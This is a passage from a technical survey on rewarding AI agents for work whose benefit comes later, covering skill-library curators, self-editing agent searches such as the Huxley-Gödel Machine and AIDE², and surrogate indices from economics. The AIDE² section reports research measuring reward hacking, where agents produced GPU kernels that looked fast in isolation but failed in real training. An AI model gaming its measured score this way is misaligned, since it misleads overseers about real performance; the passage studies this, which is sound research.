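The group average corrects part of this bias. All eight chains have the same two tasks, so the tasks' difficulty cancels out. Once every chain writes and uses skills, the extra reward for using them also cancels out. The function with an 80% success rate then earns 1.8 and the one with 50% earns 1.5, so training favours the better function. The bias is strongest while some chains use skills and others don't, which is probably early in training. After that, the reward still doesn't discourage unnecessary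 skills.

Wang and colleagues also tried a reward without this bias. It adds 1 to the reward for both tasks whenever both succeed, whether or not the second uses a skill. Agents trained this way completed 56.6% of scenarios, compared with 55.4% when each task earned only its own reward and 60.7% with the bonus for use. The 1.2-point gain over separate rewards is less than one scenario, and the share of individual tasks completed fell from 69.8% to 67.9%. So rewarding later success alone brought no clear benefit.

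The likely reason is that most successful chains early in training don't use skills, so the reward for later success reinforces working without them. Agents trained this way ended up using skills even less than agents that earned only each task's own reward. The bonus for using skills overcomes this by getting the agent to practise. It seems to have made the agent use skills more often but not more effectively, because tasks that used a skill succeeded about equally often under all three rewards.

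### Training a separate curator

In SAGE, the same model writes the skills and does the tasks. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, May 2026) splits these jobs between two models. The *executor* does the tasks and never changes. The *curator*, an 8-billion-parameter model, learns to edit a library of short Markdown documents.

Training uses groups of related tasks, with ten tasks per group for ALFWorld (the simulated household) and WebShop (the simulated online shop). The library starts empty. A keyword search finds up to five relevant skills for each task, and the executor attempts the task with them. The curator then reads the record of the attempt and the executor model's own judgement of whether it succeeded, and adds, rewrites or deletes skills before the next task begins.

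The trainer runs the whole sequence eight times and rewards each run with

r = r_task + r_valid + 0.1 × r_quality + 0.05 × r_short

For a group of n tasks, the four parts are:

- r_task = (number of successes on tasks 2 to n) / (n − 1). The first task doesn't count, because the library was still empty.
- r_valid = the average share of the curator's editing commands that run correctly.
- r_quality = the average score that another model gives the edits for being general, reusable, practical and faithful to the record.
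- r_short = the average of 1 − (length of the library / length of the curator's input), which discourages copying whole records into the library.

On paper, the later tasks have the most influence on training. With ten tasks, one more success adds 0.11 to the reward, which is more than the quality score can contribute in total if it runs from 0 to 1. The term for valid commands has the same weight as the later tasks, but it cancels out of the group comparison once the curator reliably writes valid commands.

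The ALFWorld results below use an 8-billion-parameter executor. ReasoningBank, the strongest competing method, stores lessons from past attempts without training a curator.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 47.9% |
| ReasoningBank | 55.7% |
| SkillOS, curator before training | 53.1% |
| SkillOS, trained on random task sequences | 57.3% |
| SkillOS, no quality term | 58.6% |
| SkillOS, no length term | 60.0% |
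| SkillOS | 61.2% |

Training the curator added 8.1 points. The small trained curator helped the executor more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model that reached only 50.7% as an untrained curator.

The ablations don't show how much of the gain came from rewarding success on later tasks, because Ouyang and colleagues never removed the reward term for it. A curator trained only to write valid, short edits that a judge rates highly might also have improved. The best indirect evidence comes from the random sequences, because shuffling the tasks weakens the link between an edit and later success but leaves the other three terms largely intact. Shuffling lowered performance by 3.9 points, about half the gain from training. Removing the quality term lowered it by 2.6 points, and removing the length term by 1.2. All these differences are smaller than the 4.6-point standard deviation across the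 full system's three runs, so even their order is uncertain.

### Which edits deserve the credit

SkillOS gives every edit in a run the same advantage, just as GRPO does with every token in an attempt. The edit after the tenth task gets full credit although no task follows it. In *EASE*, Xiong and Tan (2026) measured how often such credit might be misplaced. They trained SkillOS curators for three executors. On ALFWorld, the search retrieved only 48.6% of new or rewritten skills within the next 20 tasks, so the rest could hardly have affected those tasks.

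EASE, which appeared in September, narrows the credit with two tests:

1. A later task must retrieve the edited skill, or it must be one that would have retrieved the old version. The second condition allows credit for deleting a bad skill.
2. On at least one such task, the executor's actions must differ from its actions without any skills by more than they normally vary from run to run.

Edits that fail either test don't affect the training update. Dropping both tests lowered success on ALFWorld by 4.8 to 6.5 points, depending on the executor. When Xiong and Tan instead excluded the same share of edits at random, success was about as low as with no tests, so the benefit came from choosing the right edits to exclude.

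The tests don't show whether an edit helped. If a run does well, an edit that changed the executor's behaviour for the worse still gets credit. The second test also compares behaviour with all the retrieved skills against behaviour with none, so one skill can pass because of another. Xiong and Tan call the method approximate attribution, and check its edits with a comparison like the one used for the rollback reward. Undoing a single EASE edit lowered success by 2.67 points on average, compared with 1.67 for SkillOS. With 200 comparisons for each of three executors, that is a net gain of 16 tasks for EASE and 10 for SkillOS, too small a difference to show that EASE's edits are better.

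EASE mainly addresses a different problem: a skill's value depends on the model that reads it. On ALFWorld, the executor Qwen3-8B succeeded on 50.0% of tasks with the SkillOS curator trained for it, 41.1% with a curator trained for the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and 39.6% with no memory. Across three benchmarks, mismatched curators scored 2.3 to 10.0 points lower than matched ones. Ouyang and colleagues had found that their curators transferred well, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro from 66.4% to 80.2% on ALFWorld even though training had used a much smaller executor. The findings are compatible, because a curator trained for another model can help a good deal and still do worse than one trained for the executor.

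EASE gives its curator a running summary of the executor's last 16 tasks, including how often the environment rejected its actions and how well it recovered. An executor that keeps attempting impossible actions may need skills with explicit checks, while one that makes fewer such errors may do better with shorter advice. A single curator trained on three executors with this summary beat the matched SkillOS curators on ALFWorld by 3.4 to 5.0 points. It also had the best average score on three executors not used in its training. A reward based on one executor's later success may favour skills that suit only that executor, which is a problem for developers who replace models every few months.

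Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Skill1*, which also dates from May, avoid waiting for later tasks. One model selects a skill, uses it, and writes a new one after the attempt. Each stored skill has a utility U, a running average of the results of attempts that retrieved it. The reward for writing a new skill is

r − (highest U among the skills retrieved for this attempt)

where r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the best available skill has a utility of 0.9, a success earns 0.1 for the new skill. If the best has a utility of 0.3, the success earns 0.7. The idea is to pay more for skills that cover situations the library handles badly.

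Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal reward would measure how a new skill affects future tasks, and they offer this one as a substitute. It is a weak substitute because the result of the attempt is already fixed when the model starts writing its account, so a clear account and a useless account of the same successful attempt would earn the same reward. The reward can identify attempts worth recording, but it can't directly train the model to record them well.

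Skill1 nevertheless reached 97.5% on ALFWorld, compared with 94.9% without the reward for writing skills and 80.9% without any library. These figures aren't comparable with those for SkillOS, because Skill1 also trains the model that does the tasks. GiGPO, which compares actions from matching states, reached 90.8% with the same base model and no library. Much of this performance is therefore possible without a library.

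### Keeping the records and deciding later

All these systems choose what to write before anyone knows which task will need it. Zhou, Li and colleagues argued in *Just-in-Time Memory* (September 2026) that this is too early. A summary discards details that a later task may need, and one fixed summary has to serve many tasks. The trainer also has to wait for a relevant task to find out whether the summary was useful.

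Their system, JitMem, stores the full records of tasks that appear to have succeeded. When a new task arrives, a keyword search finds similar records, and a curator reads them together with the new task and writes a short briefing for the executor. The briefing applies only to that task, so the trainer can generate several, try the task with each, and reward the curator immediately. The same record can yield different advice for different tasks. In one example, a record from the simulated household led to advice about heating when the task was to put a hot potato in the fridge, and about placing objects when the task was to put a newspaper on the sofa.

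The comparison below uses the same 8-billion-parameter model as executor and as the starting point for both curators.

| Version | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 47.9% | 9.8% |
| SkillOS, untrained curator | 53.1% | 13.6% |
| JitMem, untrained curator | 60.5% | 11.7% |
| SkillOS | 61.2% | 16.5% |
| JitMem | 77.4% | 32.8% |

Training raised the success rate on ALFWorld by 16.9 points for JitMem and 8.1 points for SkillOS. JitMem's curator received 100 updates and SkillOS's received 60, but each SkillOS run covers ten tasks instead of one. If both systems count batches the same way, SkillOS used about six times as many task attempts on ALFWorld for about half the gain. This fits the earlier calculations about late rewards.

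JitMem also differs in showing its curator each task before the executor attempts it, which lets the curator advise from its own knowledge as well as from records. To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave the trained curator no records. Success on ALFWorld fell by up to 14.8 points, to the level of the untrained version or below, so the records are essential. Hiding the current task from the curator lowered success by up to 11.4 points, which supports the argument for waiting until the task is known. However, JitMem needs an extra model call for every task, and on two of three customer-service domains, no memory method, including JitMem, clearly beat an agent without memory.

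For notes and procedures, this is a strong case against trying to reward each act of writing. Storage is cheap, so an agent can keep nearly everything and decide later what to use. JitMem still discards failed attempts early, and keeping them lowered the untrained version's success by 1.5 to 3.4 points.

The same approach doesn't work for a repair. A full record of how one agent patched the date fault might help the next agent patch it faster, but the fault would still be there. The agent has to decide whether to spend the extra 30 minutes on the repair before the later tasks arrive, and it can learn when to do so only from a reward that counts those tasks. JitMem's reward also gives the executor no reason to leave clearer records for others.

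### When related tasks are hard to recognise

SAGE's main result assumes the agent knows which scenario each task belongs to and sees only skills from that scenario. In practice, an agent has to search a shared library. The table shows the trained agent's results with three search methods, and its results after training on chains of three tasks instead of two.

| SAGE version | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed |
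|---|---|---|
| Skills from the same scenario | 72.0% | 60.7% |
| Skills from the task with the most similar wording | 72.0% | 60.1% |
| Skills from the task closest in meaning | 69.6% | 59.5% |
| Skills that best match the task description | 66.3% | 56.0% |
| Trained on three-task chains | 70.6% | 54.8% |

Searching by wording works almost perfectly because tasks in an AppWorld scenario have nearly the same wording, which real requests often don't. The fourth row is the most realistic test because the agent searches the skills themselves instead of looking for a matching task. Its completion rate was 5.1 points lower than with an empty library, though it needed fewer steps.

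Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, show that a skill that helps with one kind of task can hurt performance on others. Their agent repairs small programs grouped into labelled families, such as faults in ordering or at the boundaries of a range. After each round it writes a short skill, and keeps it only if tests show that it helps the current family without harming earlier ones. Using the same saved programs, they found that the average score was 0.713 when the accepted skills were applied to every family and 0.816 when each was applied only to its own, compared with 0.775 for an agent that learned nothing.

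These skills had passed their tests, but the tests couldn't cover task families that hadn't appeared yet. Chain training has the same limitation, because a chain of only related tasks can't reveal how a skill affects unrelated ones. A trainer could add a few unrelated tasks to each chain, so that a skill that interferes with them lowers the reward.

The tasks came with family labels, which will often be unavailable in practice. In a separate comparison, choosing skills by matching words instead of labels lowered the average score by 0.026. A model can also label tasks for training. Ouyang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro tag mathematics problems with their concepts, strategies and common mistakes, and then grouped problems with overlapping tags.

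### When related tasks are far apart

Training chains are short and full of related tasks, while real work may bring a related task only after weeks. A curator trained on short chains can still be useful over longer periods. EASE trained its curator on ten tasks of one type at a time and tested it on a stream of 134 tasks of six mixed types. Letting the curator keep editing the library after task 64, rather than freezing it, raised success on the remaining tasks by 2.4 to 5.9 points. Task order made little difference, with success between 54.2% and 57.5% across six shuffled streams.

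The benefit of longer training chains is less clear. SAGE completed fewer scenarios with three-task chains than with two-task chains, and used 75% more tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first task produces most of the useful skills, so later tasks offer little chance to earn credit for new ones. The libraries in a group also diverge as the chain grows. By the third task, an attempt may score above the group's average only because it inherited a better library. SkillOS used ten-task chains successfully, but it keeps the executor fixed and rewards the run as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues also didn't compare chain lengths.

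Grouping related tasks makes learning much faster. Suppose a skill raises success by 10 points on one of six equally common types of task. In a chain of ten tasks of that type, the skill adds 0.9 successes over the nine tasks after the first. In a random chain, an average of 1.5 of those nine tasks would be of that type, so the skill adds 0.15 successes. By the earlier formula for late rewards, the gain equals two standard errors after about 22 runs of each choice with related tasks, compared with 800 with random ones.

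But grouping also affects how much future benefit the agent learns to expect from a repair. In a two-task chain, repairing the nightly job takes 30 extra minutes and saves at most 10 minutes of patching, so a reward based on time would favour the patch even if the fault were certain to recur. In a chain of ten tasks that all trigger the fault, the repair saves 90 minutes, so the same reward would favour the repair. If the fault recurs in only 3% of tasks in practice, the repair takes 100 tasks to recover the extra 30 minutes, and an agent trained on the ten-task chain would repair far too often.

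A trainer who knows the real recurrence rate can correct for this. If the fault comes up in 3% of tasks and the program has another 200 tasks ahead, the fault will recur about six times. The trainer can run one or two tasks that trigger it, with and without the repair, and multiply the average saving by six. If the average is 10 minutes, the repair saves 60 minutes for 30 minutes of extra work, and the chain doesn't need to include all 200 tasks to show this. But the recurrence rate and the program's remaining life are forecasts, and for a new kind of fault there may be no records to base them on.

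## Judging self-modifying agents by their descendants

When an agent can edit its own program, one edit may improve the edits that come after it. For example, a log of which changes have worked before may not help with today's tasks but still improve every later edit. To measure the log's value, a developer has to look at later versions of the agent, called its descendants. The systems below leave the language model unchanged and edit the *scaffold*, which is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around it.

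### From proofs to benchmark scores

*Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected future reward. The proof has to cover everything the rewrite leads to, including later rewrites. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for an agent built around a language model.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the Gödel machine's proof with a coding benchmark. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version and adds it to an archive. Weaker versions stay in the archive so the search can return to them. The system picks parents partly at random, favouring agents with high scores and few children. This design assumes that an agent that codes better will also be better at editing itself.

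### Scoring a whole family

Wang, Piękos and colleagues challenged that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (October 2025). They found that some high-scoring agents had descendants that stopped improving, while some lower-scoring agents had descendants that improved much more. Their system evaluates an agent by its *clade*, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

The *clade metaproductivity* (CMP) of agent a is the success rate that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

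CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where U(a′) is the success rate of agent a′ and the maximum runs over a and all its descendants. The definition uses the maximum because the developer will only use the best agent. During the search, most of those descendants don't exist yet, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses an estimate based on the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by a and its descendants / tests taken by a and its descendants

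A family's pooled success rate is an average, so it can rank families differently from the success rate of their best agent. Suppose one family has agents with success rates of 90%, 30% and 30%, and another has three agents at 60%. The first family has the best agent, but if all agents take the same number of tests, its pooled rate is only 50%. The system reduces this problem by testing promising agents more often. If the 90% agent takes 60 tests and the other two take 10 each, the first family's pooled rate rises to 75%.

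At each step, the system either tests an agent on one more task or has an agent produce a child. After N tests, it adds a new agent if N^0.6 is at least the number of agents it already has, so 800 tests allow about 55 agents. It chooses the parent by *Thompson sampling*. For each agent, it draws a random number from

Beta(τ(1 + s), τ(1 + f))

where s and f are the numbers of tests the clade has passed and failed. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. The distribution centres close to the pooled success rate and is wider when there are fewer tests, so little-tested families still get chances. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains of it, which makes the draws less random as the search goes on.

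### A lower-scoring parent with better descendants

In this invented example, A and B are children of the same starting agent. Each has two children of its own, and every agent has taken 20 tests.

| Agent | Parent | Tests passed | Own rate | Pooled rate of clade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Starting agent | 12 | 60% | 55% |
| A1 | A | 11 | 55% | 55% |
| A2 | A | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| B | Starting agent | 10 | 50% | 65% |
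| B1 | B | 13 | 65% | 65% |
| B2 | B | 16 | 80% | 80% |

A's own score is higher, but B's family has passed 39 of 60 tests and A's only 33. With τ at 1, Thompson sampling picks B over A about 87% of the time. Once the search has used three quarters of its budget, τ is 4 and Thompson sampling picks B about 99% of the time.

Before A and B had children, though, each clade contained only one agent, and the system would have picked A about 73% of the time. The pooled rate can't reflect B's potential until B has descendants, and B gets its first child only because the draws are random.

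The system will probably expand B2 next rather than B, because B2's pooled rate is even higher. A search that used each agent's own score would probably do the same. The two approaches differ if B2's children perform poorly. B2's pooled rate then falls and the system expands other agents, while a search that always edits the top scorer keeps editing B2.

### What the theorem covers

Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the exact CMP of every agent could act as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's success counts, that tests are repeatable and don't affect each other, that each self-edit uses one unit of a known budget, and that proofs use none of it.

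The machine in the proof chooses between a parent and one child, and the one it keeps becomes the next parent. It can never go back to the other, so every agent it can still reach descends from the one it keeps. An agent's CMP is therefore the expected final result of keeping it, and the best choice is the agent with the higher CMP.

The theorem is a limited result, because any search would be optimal given advance knowledge of how each choice would turn out. It doesn't show how good the pooled estimate is. The assumptions also exclude much real work. For example, an agent that maintains a live service changes the conditions for later tests, and it would get no credit for useful work done before the search ends.

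### How well pooled scores predict

To test the estimate, Wang and colleagues compared it with the highest success rate among each agent's descendants. They left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained its best descendant, since including them would have made the comparison circular. The table shows the correlations. The weighted ones count predictions based on more tests more heavily. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) is an earlier system that always edits the best version so far.

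| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | Unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Own score, Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Pooled score, Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The pooled score did better throughout, although its unweighted lead on SWE-bench Verified is small. It also had an unfair advantage, because this version needs results from the branches of at least two of an agent's children, while the agent's own score is available as soon as it has taken some tests. The pooled score is a better summary of how a family has done, but it can't be used as an early forecast.

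*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) provides separate evidence from a search for new variants of GRPO. The search kept three parents per round, and in 11 of 21 rounds the highest-scoring parent did not have the best descendant. In one round, the top parent scored 47.3 and its best descendant scored 48.4, while a parent that scored 44.2 had a descendant that scored 52.5. However, picking a parent at random would miss the one with the best descendant in 14 of 21 rounds on average. A parent's own score therefore seems to be a weak guide to which parent will have the best descendant, though probably better than chance.

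The gains in the search itself were modest. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 40% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages, the scores were 30.5%, 27.1% and 20.3%. The lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine was two tasks on each benchmark. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used less than half as much processor time on SWE-bench Verified and about a seventh as much on Polyglot, but it ran edits and tests in parallel, which is unrelated to how it chose parents.

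Thompson sampling may also explain part of the lead. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a search that switched from random selection to Thompson sampling and changed nothing else. The number of null runs fell by more than half.

In a larger run with 8,000 tests, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised success on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, the final agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for a leading human-designed agent using the same model. The edits helped with new tasks, but there was no matching search that chose parents by their own scores, so it's unclear whether pooling descendants' results caused the improvement.

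### Improving the editor

Outside programming, there is less reason to expect a high-scoring agent to be good at editing itself, because learning to review papers, for example, doesn't teach an agent to rewrite code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that makes edits into one program and lets the agent rewrite both.

The metric *improvement@k* measures an agent's skill as an editor of agents. The editing code stays fixed while it produces k new agents, and the score is the gain in test performance from the starting agent to the best new one. Every editor gets the same number of attempts.

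Zhang and colleagues first let agents improve at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. From each of five runs, they picked the agent whose descendants had gained the most, discounting gains more with each generation because later gains are harder to attribute to the original agent. They then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems.

| What they transferred | Median improvement@50 | 95% interval |
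|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task-solving code | 0.10 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Editing code | 0.62 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Both | 0.63 | 0.54–0.63 |

The transferred agents scored zero on the new task at first, like the untrained one, so their own scores did not reflect how much better they were at editing. Their editing code had gained useful features, such as tracking scores across versions and keeping notes on what to try next.

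But the advantage shrank when the agents could keep rewriting their editing code. After 200 rounds, the best agents reached 0.64 from a transferred start and 0.61 from an untrained one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The earlier edits gave the agents a head start, but there is no good evidence that they raised the level the agents could eventually reach.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) kept the clade-based choice of parents but gave the agent better evidence for each edit. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, an agent edits itself after studying one failed attempt. In the new system, it can also compare its attempts at two different tasks, or compare its own attempt with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line. Both systems had a budget of 200 tests and 24 new agents. The last two rows show how the agents developed on Polyglot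 performed on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Start | Huxley-Gödel | Mendel Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Since both systems choose parents the same way, the difference should come from the edits. The Huxley-Gödel agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but almost nothing elsewhere. A high pooled score therefore shows that a family did well on the benchmark used in the search, but its improvements may not help much on other work.

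Liu and colleagues ran few repeats, and their ablation suggests that chance affected the results. Without comparisons between lines, the new system scored 74.6% on Polyglot, below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, even though it still had an extra source of evidence. Comparing lines also makes credit harder to assign. If an agent copies a technique from another line, its child joins only the copying agent's family, so the family where the technique originated gets no credit.

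Pooling scores also requires all the tests to use the same standard. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses the clade rule with a code reviewer that improves during the search. Whenever a better reviewer replaces the current one, the system deletes the results that depended on the old reviewer. Its best agent passed 82.1% of held-out software tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with fixed evaluators.

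### Selection by a hidden grade

In September, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tried a simpler rule that keeps an edit only if the edited agent immediately does better. Their system, AIDE² from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent improves code for tasks such as training a machine-learning model, guided by a public score and limited to a fixed budget in dollars. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's program. The system keeps the rewrite only if the new version's average score on private data, which the research agent never sees, beats the best so far.

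Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two other runs accepted two and four rewrites. Hiding the grade made a difference, because about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score.

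Repeated selection on the same private data can still favour lucky rewrites. The seven accepted rewrites raised the grade by an average of only 0.011 each, and Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs. They therefore tested the agents on four benchmarks not used for selection. ALE-Bench uses programming contests, MLE-Bench uses machine-learning competitions, FML-Bench uses research codebases, and WeatherBench 2 involves improving a physics-based weather model.

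| Benchmark | Starting agent | After step 47 | After step 85 | Engineers' agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| FML-Bench (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The final agent did better than the starting one on all four benchmarks. The rewrites accepted after step 47 clearly helped only on ALE-Bench. One of the main changes replaced the full history in each prompt with a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left money for more attempts.

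Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking on a type of task that the outer loop never used. The agents sped up small GPU programs called kernels and saw only each kernel's speed in an isolated test. The researchers then used the kernels to train real neural networks. They counted a case as reward hacking if the isolated speedup was more than 2% and either less than half of it carried over to training or the kernel crashed. Across 38 combinations of kernel and network, the rate fell from 55% (21 cases) for the starting agent to 39% after step 47 and 32% (12 cases) after step 85. The rate for the engineers' agent was 39%.

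The fall in reward hacking is encouraging because the grade did not measure it directly. One explanation is that hidden data favours agents whose gains hold up outside the visible test. But the evidence comes from one lineage, and nobody has tested which rewrites were responsible. The final agent's prompts also include a reminder that private data will decide the score, which might account for much of the fall. The definition of reward hacking also counts honest failures, such as a kernel that is fast on its own but poorly suited to a real network.

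The final agent also repaired a private scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one of them failed. The repair was legitimate, but some of the increase in the grade may come from the repair rather than from better research.

Like the rollback reward, AIDE²'s rule gives no credit for groundwork that helps only in later rewrites. To see whether the improved agent was also a better editor, Srikanth and colleagues had the version from step 47 run the outer loop. They compared it with the engineers' agent in three runs each, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, but three runs each were too few to show whether either is the better editor.

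### The edit, the luck or the compute

If agent B's descendants do better than agent A's, B's edit may have made later edits better. But B's descendants may also have done better by chance, or because the search produced more of them.

The maximum depends heavily on the number of children. Suppose every parent's children have success rates that vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 5 children will average 55.8%, and the best of 20 will average 59.3%, so a parent with more children looks more productive even if its edit did nothing. The pooled average doesn't grow with family size. However, the search gives more children to agents whose first children scored well, so an agent that gets lucky early receives more compute and more chances to produce a good agent.

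Luck also affects test scores. Wang and colleagues noticed that many new agents passed their first ten tests and then did worse, because agents finish easy tasks sooner and those results arrive first. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), the candidate with the highest score on a quick test did worse on the full benchmark as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool was more likely to include a flawed candidate that the quick test rated highest.

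Even with plenty of tests and equal compute, the pooled score credits B with everything its descendants do. If B2 added a debugging tool that would have worked just as well in A, B's edit contributed nothing to that gain. A developer could check for this by adding the tool to A, or by removing B's edit from B2, as in the removal tests for skills.

The fairest way to value an edit is to run several searches from the agent with the edit and several from the agent without it, all with the same budget, and compare the best agents on held-out tasks. This takes a lot of compute. If the final results vary between searches with a standard deviation of 5 points and the edit adds 2 points, the developer needs about 100 searches of each kind to detect the effect reliably. Descendant scores can still guide a search, because a poor choice of parent wastes only a few attempts. Using them to reward individual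 edits would take far more repeated searches than any of these studies could run.

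## Predicting lasting benefit from early signals

Pooled descendant scores and chains of tasks both give credit only after the later work is done, so a developer needs a forecast to act sooner. Economists and medical researchers have the same problem. A job-training programme can affect employment for many years, and a cancer trial may take years to show whether a drug helps patients live longer. Researchers therefore look at early results, such as a trainee's first wages or the size of a tumour.

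### The surrogate index

Statisticians call an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome a *surrogate*. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one forecast. They use two sets of data. Historical records contain the early measurements and the long-run outcome, but not the change under study. A new experiment records who got the change and what the early measurements were, but the long-run outcome is still in the future. The method has three steps:

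1. Use the historical records to learn the average long-run outcome Y for each combination of early measurements S and background characteristics X. This average is the *surrogate index*, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].
2. Calculate the index for every case in the new experiment.
3. Compare its average with and without the change.

If the experiment assigns the change at random, then

forecast effect = average of μ(S, X) with the change − average of μ(S, X) without it

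When the index is a simple weighted sum, this becomes

forecast effect = b₁ΔS₁ + b₂ΔS₂ + …

where ΔS₁ is the change's effect on one early measurement, and b₁ is how much the expected long-run outcome rises in the historical records for each extra unit of that measurement.

Suppose a company's records show that each minute saved in the first week after a fix is associated with 8 minutes saved over the year, and each added test that would catch the original fault with another 30. (These numbers are invented.) The company tells its agent to repair the cause of a random half of new faults and patch the rest. On average, a repair saves 5 more minutes than a patch in the first week and adds 0.4 more tests. After that week, the company can forecast that a repair will save 8 × 5 + 30 × 0.4 = 52 more minutes than a patch over the year, so a repair that takes 30 minutes longer looks worthwhile.

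The forecast is correct on average if three assumptions hold:

- **Unconfoundedness:** after adjusting for background characteristics, the cases that get the change would otherwise have done no better or worse than the rest. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Surrogacy:** the early measurements carry the whole effect. Among cases with the same early measurements and background, knowing which ones got the change would not help to predict the long-run outcome.
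- **Comparability:** the learned relation still holds. The same early measurements lead to the same long-run outcomes, on average, in the new experiment as in the old records.

Athey and colleagues prove that the two data sets can't show whether these assumptions are true together, because neither contains both the change and the long-run outcome. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) gives a way to correct for some hidden influences, but it still has to assume that the change affects the long-run outcome only through the early measurements.

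That assumption is hard to meet for lasting improvements. If the only early measurement is how often the date fault recurs in the next five tasks, a patch that gets through those tasks by luck has the same forecast as a repair. More early measurements can help, such as whether the faulty code is still in the program.

### When the early signal points the wrong way

Surrogacy can also fail when something else affects both the early measurement and the later outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service, where people with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions. An index learned from past records includes the effect of free time in its estimate of the effect of watching, so it overestimates how much a change that increases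 viewing will improve retention.

In the *surrogate paradox*, a change improves an early measurement that normally goes with better long-run results, yet makes the long-run result worse. Suppose a service has 800 loyal subscribers and 200 who are close to leaving. A new feature leads the loyal ones to watch an hour more per week and the others to watch half an hour less, so average viewing rises by 0.7 hours. The loyal subscribers would have stayed anyway, but ten of the others cancel, and retention falls by one percentage point.

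Bibaut and colleagues suggest learning the relation between viewing and retention from many past randomised experiments. These show what happened to retention when a change raised viewing, rather than whether people who watch more tend to stay.

### Tests against known outcomes

To test the index in practice, Athey and colleagues applied it to a trial whose long-run results they already had. In the late 1980s, a Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients assigned places at random. In Riverside, it raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the next nine years. Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's long-run results, learned the index from 13,725 people in three other locations, and forecast the effect from the first few quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments.

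| Quarters of early data | Effect on employment so far | Forecast from the index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The index's forecast after six quarters was close to the true effect, but its forecast after one quarter was far too low. The early gain in employment was nearly twice the true effect because much of it later faded. Athey and colleagues could tell that six quarters were enough only because they had the nine-year results. They propose building a public library of indices that have worked for particular kinds of programme.

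Accuracy also depends heavily on the assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the same six quarters of data would have been compatible with any effect on employment from −18.6 to +12.4 points. Athey and colleagues checked comparability with the full data and found a small but statistically significant difference between Riverside and the other places, so a forecast can be good even when an assumption is slightly wrong.

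A broader test, *Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects Without Long-Term Outcome Data*, covered nine long-running trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by an average of 0.05 standard deviations, probably in part because it lacked some important early measurements. Its estimates were more precise than those from the actual long-run results, with standard errors about half as large. An agent rewarded by such an index would invest slightly too little in lasting improvements.

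The bias did not appear to be smaller when the index predicted historical outcomes more accurately. A developer therefore can't validate an index just by checking how well it predicts outcomes in old records, and the same is true of the critics in Moghaddasi's wildfire study.

### What online platforms have learned

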